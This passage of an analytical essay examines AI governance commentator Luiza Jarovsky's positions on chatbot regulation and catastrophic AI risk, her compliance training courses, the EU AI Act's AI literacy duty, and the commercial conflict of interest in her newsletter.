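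But ITIF also writes that child suicides, violent shootings and the radicalisation of young people have created a clear need for effective chatbot rules. ITIF opposes most of the proposed laws, so this concession in August 2026 makes Jarovsky's warning of spring 2025 look well founded. The remaining disagreement is about methods. Her emphasis on design suggests rules for the product itself, such as limits on features that encourage dependence, which would avoid some of ITIF's objections to checking users' ages. Legislators would still have to decide which features are harmful, which is difficult because the same warm tone may comfort some users and make others dependent.

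### Hype and catastrophic risk

In December 2024 Jarovsky criticised "AI exceptionalism", the claim that AI is so different that existing laws do not apply to it. She rejects this kind of hype as an excuse to ignore the law, and had seen it most often in data protection and copyright. Her point still holds after two years of rapid progress, since data protection law covers powerful models as much as weak ones.

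Scepticism about what AI can do has aged less well. When Jarovsky published her conversation with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna about AI hype in September 2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and many predictions about it were speculative. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge 2026, written with Andrea Miotti) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. In September, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix 2026) described news of a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents, and of Anthropic blocking a possible attempt to use its AI to make biological weapons. Companies still exaggerate, but by late 2026 nobody could reasonably dismiss dangerous capabilities as marketing.

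Jarovsky does not seem to have expected AI to fizzle out. In April 2025 she was already writing about "The End of Art as We Know It". Her February 2026 essay "Against AI Idolatry" opposed reverence for AI, which is different from doubting its abilities. That April she wrote in edition 284 that nobody could fully predict the world two decades ahead, but that generative AI had already created important social divides. Her October edition on AI agents exploring on their own shows that she was also following newer systems.

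Her priorities are clearest in the newsletter's description of itself, which Newsletterly copied in April 2026. It lists 19 problems, including bias, manipulation, dependency, surveillance, unemployment and lack of control. The list is alphabetical, so it does not rank them. It omits artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. "Lack of control" and "disempowerment" could describe humanity losing control to such a system, but they could equally describe a worker who cannot challenge an algorithm's decision. The list also omits cyberattacks and weapons, a noticeable gap by September 2026, though it ends with "and more".

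ControlAI, the group that published Bilge's post, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. People who put catastrophic risk first argue that society can repair more ordinary harms. A court can compensate someone denied a job by a biased system, and a parliament can replace a bad privacy law. But nobody could reverse an engineered pandemic, or easily regain control of an AI more capable than its makers. On this view, even a modest chance of such a disaster justifies dealing with it first.

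The argument is strong if the chance is more than tiny and the time to prepare is short, and the events of 2026 make both assumptions easier to accept. But it doesn't justify neglecting the harms on Jarovsky's list. These are already happening to people, and an authority that learns to inspect a recruitment system will have some of the staff and legal powers it needs to inspect a more dangerous one. The two agendas compete for political attention much more than they conflict over rules.

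They also share a distrust of self-regulation. Bilge cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. If the report is right, it illustrates Jarovsky's complaint about ethics washing better than most examples from ordinary compliance, because the company had written its own safety framework and could reorganise the people who applied it. Hendrix raised a similar question about "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: who would set the pace? Jarovsky had already called on elected authorities to decide in March.

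The AI Omnibus set back Jarovsky's agenda more than ControlAI's. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, where bias and opacity are everyday problems, but not the rules that require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules were still due to begin on 2 August 2026.

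## The training courses and their place in the compliance profession

Jarovsky sells courses for people who work in AI compliance or want to. The courses are probably the larger part of her business, and they give her a commercial interest in the rules she writes about.

### From Implement Privacy to the AI Governance Training

According to the podcast's Apple page, Jarovsky was calling her company the Academy rather than Implement Privacy by the last episode, on 26 May 2024. In Podcast Guru's copy of another episode's notes, a link labelled with the Academy's new address still led to Implement Privacy's site.

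That June, Jarovsky was enrolling people in two four-week bootcamps. One covered the EU AI Act and met on Tuesdays. The other, "Emerging Challenges in AI, Tech & Privacy", met on Wednesdays and was in its eighth cohort. Both started at 10 a.m. Pacific time, early evening in most of western Europe, so privacy officers there could attend after work. Readers who registered by that Friday got 10 per cent off. June's recorded course covered limited-risk systems under the Act and included a video lesson, extra material, a quiz and a certificate. Jarovsky also offered to train companies' teams.

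By the spring of 2025 Jarovsky was advertising a longer course, the AI Governance Training, with eight live lessons and 15 hours of teaching. Its 20th cohort was due to start in May, according to her notice for her talk with Daniel Solove. That number probably includes the earlier bootcamps. She does not mention a price, an exam or credit towards a professional certification in the notice.

The Academy's own totals are more than 750 attendees by June 2024 and, on Jarovsky's Reletter profile, over 1,400 in April 2026. That is about 650 more in 22 months, or 30 a month. If the business began in October 2022, as the dates on her LinkedIn profile suggest, the first 750 came at about 37 a month. Both totals are rounded, and some people may have taken two courses, so the apparent slowdown may not be real. But enrolment clearly didn't grow with the newsletter, whose subscriber count more than tripled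 over the same 22 months.

One reason may be that a live course with one teacher can take only a limited number of students. Competition has also increased, and anyone with a following can start a course. Maven's *Cohort-based courses*, a catalogue of live online classes, listed several on AI governance in 2026, including a four-week programme for aspiring leaders and a six-hour workshop on risk standards.

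### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act appears to support demand for courses like Jarovsky's, but may not guarantee it. From 2 February 2025, it required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks, but does not define "sufficient".

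The AI Omnibus kept the AI literacy duty but made it easier to meet. The Council had wanted to make literacy voluntary, while Parliament wanted a more prescriptive rule. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, which requires a company to make an effort but no longer to reach a particular standard. The law firm had explained in an earlier alert that the duty is still binding. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

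Article 4 has never required a certificate. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, which summarises the European Commission's 2025 guidance, employers do not have to measure what their staff have learned either. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, lists standardised training and an AI officer among the things companies do not need. It recommends good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm. The Commission warned in its 2025 *AI literacy questions and answers* that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Training is therefore a sensible precaution, but a company can choose almost any kind.

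Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, proposed a way to decide who needs what. Their brief, for the European think tank Interface, divides people by how they use AI rather than by seniority:

| Who | What they should know | What the employer should record |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and common risks such as made-up output | Awareness training |
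| People whose job requires them to use AI | The limits of their own systems, how to check results, and when to report a problem | Training on each system, with written reasons for choosing it |
| People who operate or oversee high-risk AI | How to spot faults and bias, and when to step in | An assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year |

Jarovsky's 15-hour course suits the lawyer or privacy officer who has to sort colleagues into these groups, buy the training and record the reasons. It doesn't fit any of the groups themselves especially well. It is much more than most employees need, and they can take the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI* for free. It also can't teach a recruiter to notice when her own employer's screening software has gone wrong. Employers need far fewer of these lawyers and privacy officers than trained users to comply with the Act.

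The timing also suggests that Article 4 is not her main source of demand. Hundreds of people had taken her courses before the duty applied, and her totals show no surge afterwards. The spread of AI is probably more important. According to Eurostat figures that Velasco and colleagues cite, 20 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Among large companies, 55 per cent did. Companies that use AI have contracts to review and risks to assess whatever happens to Article 4.

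The job advertisements in edition 108 show the kind of work the courses could lead to. ByteDance wanted a senior lawyer for AI governance and technology policy, Comerica Bank an AI governance manager, and the engineering company Weir a head of data and AI governance. Rival courses aim at similar people. Swiss Cyber Institute's *AI Governance Professional Training* is for risk and legal staff, machine-learning engineers, and product or strategy managers. Among the specialist courses planned by AI Career Pro, another training company with its own newsletter, compliance had the longest waiting list, followed by risk, according to *A new path to demonstrated practitioner capability in AI governance* (2026). The Academy probably attracts similar participants, but with more privacy lawyers because of Jarovsky's background.

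### A live course or an exam

The best-known alternative is the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certification from the IAPP. The IAPP's live preparation course is almost exactly as long as Jarovsky's, at 14 hours in four sessions, and costs $1,745, or $1,545 for members (*Live Online Training*). Candidates then sit an exam. A two-day course from Global Knowledge, a commercial provider, costs €2,595 before VAT, including the exam (*IAPP Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) + Exam*).

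The AIGP also has much wider recognition. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents the training on its website, and the programme for the IAPP's June 2026 conference in Dublin shows "AIGP" first among the letters after both trainers' names. People who take Jarovsky's course have to rely on employers knowing who she is. Universities compete on reputation too. Maastricht University teaches a course named after a job, *AI Trust and Privacy Compliance Officer*, at a law firm's offices in São Paulo. A lawyer there might well find the university's name more useful on a CV than Jarovsky's, but would have to attend in person.

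The main advantage of a live course taught by a weekly commentator is that she can keep up with the law. Someone who studied the AI Act in April 2026 would have learned that the duties for recruitment software started that August. By the end of July, the date had moved to December 2027. A teacher who follows the legislation every week can correct this in the next lesson and discuss what to do with a half-finished compliance project. An exam body has to set its questions in advance and may keep testing a rule after it has changed. Participants in a live class can also ask about problems at their own company.

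But a course with one teacher depends on her judgement. In her thread about the Ghibli portraits, Jarovsky quickly concluded that people who uploaded a photo had consented to AI training. A participant who applied the same reasoning at work could choose the wrong legal basis for a whole product. An organisation with several people checking its material is more likely to catch such a mistake.

Passing an exam also tells an employer more than proof of attendance does. It shows that the person knew enough on the day to satisfy an examiner, who has less reason than the instructor of a 15-hour course to keep them happy as a customer. However, the people who make this argument usually have a commercial interest in it. The IAPP sells both the training and the certification, and AI Career Pro was about to launch its own assessed award when it argued for "demonstrated practitioner capability".

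No independent evidence settles which approach works better. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. They cite a 2024 review by Lintner, who found that the available tests were designed for students and the general public and that none had been tried across cultures. Velasco and colleagues think certification should wait until there is a valid way to measure learning, since a certificate would otherwise make untested courses look rigorous. Interface's web version of the brief, which covers the final law, leaves out the sentence about the lack of evidence but also puts measurement before certification.

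Critics of corporate training say it mostly teaches people to be productive with AI, while the law deals with how systems fail and harm people. Jarovsky's courses avoid that problem because they teach law and risk. It is unknown whether her participants, or people who pass the AIGP, remember any of the material six months later. The AIGP is the safer purchase for someone looking for a first job in AI governance because recruiters are more likely to recognise it. Someone who already has the job and needs to understand a changing law could reasonably prefer Jarovsky's courses.

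### Her influence on the profession

Jarovsky's most obvious influence is on what people in the field read. Her newsletter reaches far more people than her courses do, and Reletter found it in 59th and 115th place in Substack's charts in April 2026. LinkedIn named her a Top Voice in AI in 2023, according to her profile on Swipe Insight. Such recognition goes to people who publish often and attract attention, so it is weak evidence that specialists trust her analysis. Press coverage is weak evidence too, because reporters spread her Ghibli thread widely, including the part she got wrong.

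Recognition from institutions is better evidence of expertise, but most of what Jarovsky has received is for her earlier work on privacy. This includes the Westin award and the citations she reports from the European Commission and the OECD. Her later essays on AI have a much larger audience, but there is no comparable sign that they have influenced a law or a regulator's guidance. They may have affected how companies write their AI policies, but this would be hard to detect because those policies rarely cite newsletters and outsiders seldom see them.

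### The conflict of interest

Jarovsky comments on rules that create work for the people she trains. She has called for governments to act immediately, and stricter rules would probably bring her more customers. The newsletter's sponsors, which sell compliance software, benefit from the same rules.

The courses may earn her more than the newsletter does. If she charged about $580, only a third of the IAPP's standard price, thirty participants a month would bring in around $210,000 a year, roughly twice the highest plausible figure for subscriptions in late 2024. This is only an illustration, because some participants may have taken cheaper recorded courses.

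As a course seller, Jarovsky has more to gain from law that is complicated and keeps changing than from law that is simply stricter. The AI Omnibus weakened and delayed several duties, but it also made older course material out of date and gave practitioners something new to learn. Yet she criticised the AI Act for being long and confusing, and asked for clear principles that people could apply more easily. That counts in her favour, as does the fact that she researched fairness in data protection for years before she sold training on AI.

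The conflict is more visible in her advertising. In edition 108, she followed ten job advertisements by suggesting that readers take her courses to "land your dream AI governance job". Directly below, she promoted a video with the warning that "AI is already replacing our jobs, and everyone should have a plan", and she listed the dates of her bootcamps a little further down. Jobs may well be at risk, but she sells training for a career change, so readers have reason to check the warning against other sources.

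Her defenders can reply that she hides none of this. The newsletter's description, which Newsletterly copied, identifies her as the Academy's co-founder in its first lines, and she thanks sponsors by name. The arrangement is also common among people who teach this area of law. The law professor Daniel Solove, for example, writes a privacy blog for his training company, TeachPrivacy, whose *AI Resources* page lists his scholarship alongside cartoons that companies can license. *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy*, a LexisNexis guide for lawyers, discloses in a note that its contributors, Erica and Monica, own an AI literacy training business.

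Jarovsky discloses what she sells, so readers can allow for it, and this is a good answer to any suggestion that she deceives them. It is a weaker answer to the worry that her business affects which subjects she chooses and how urgent she makes them sound, because readers cannot see the editions she decided not to write. The problem is worse because the practice is common, and a second expert they consult may sell training too. On Article 4, at least, readers can turn to the Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur, which explain the duty for free and do not sell courses.
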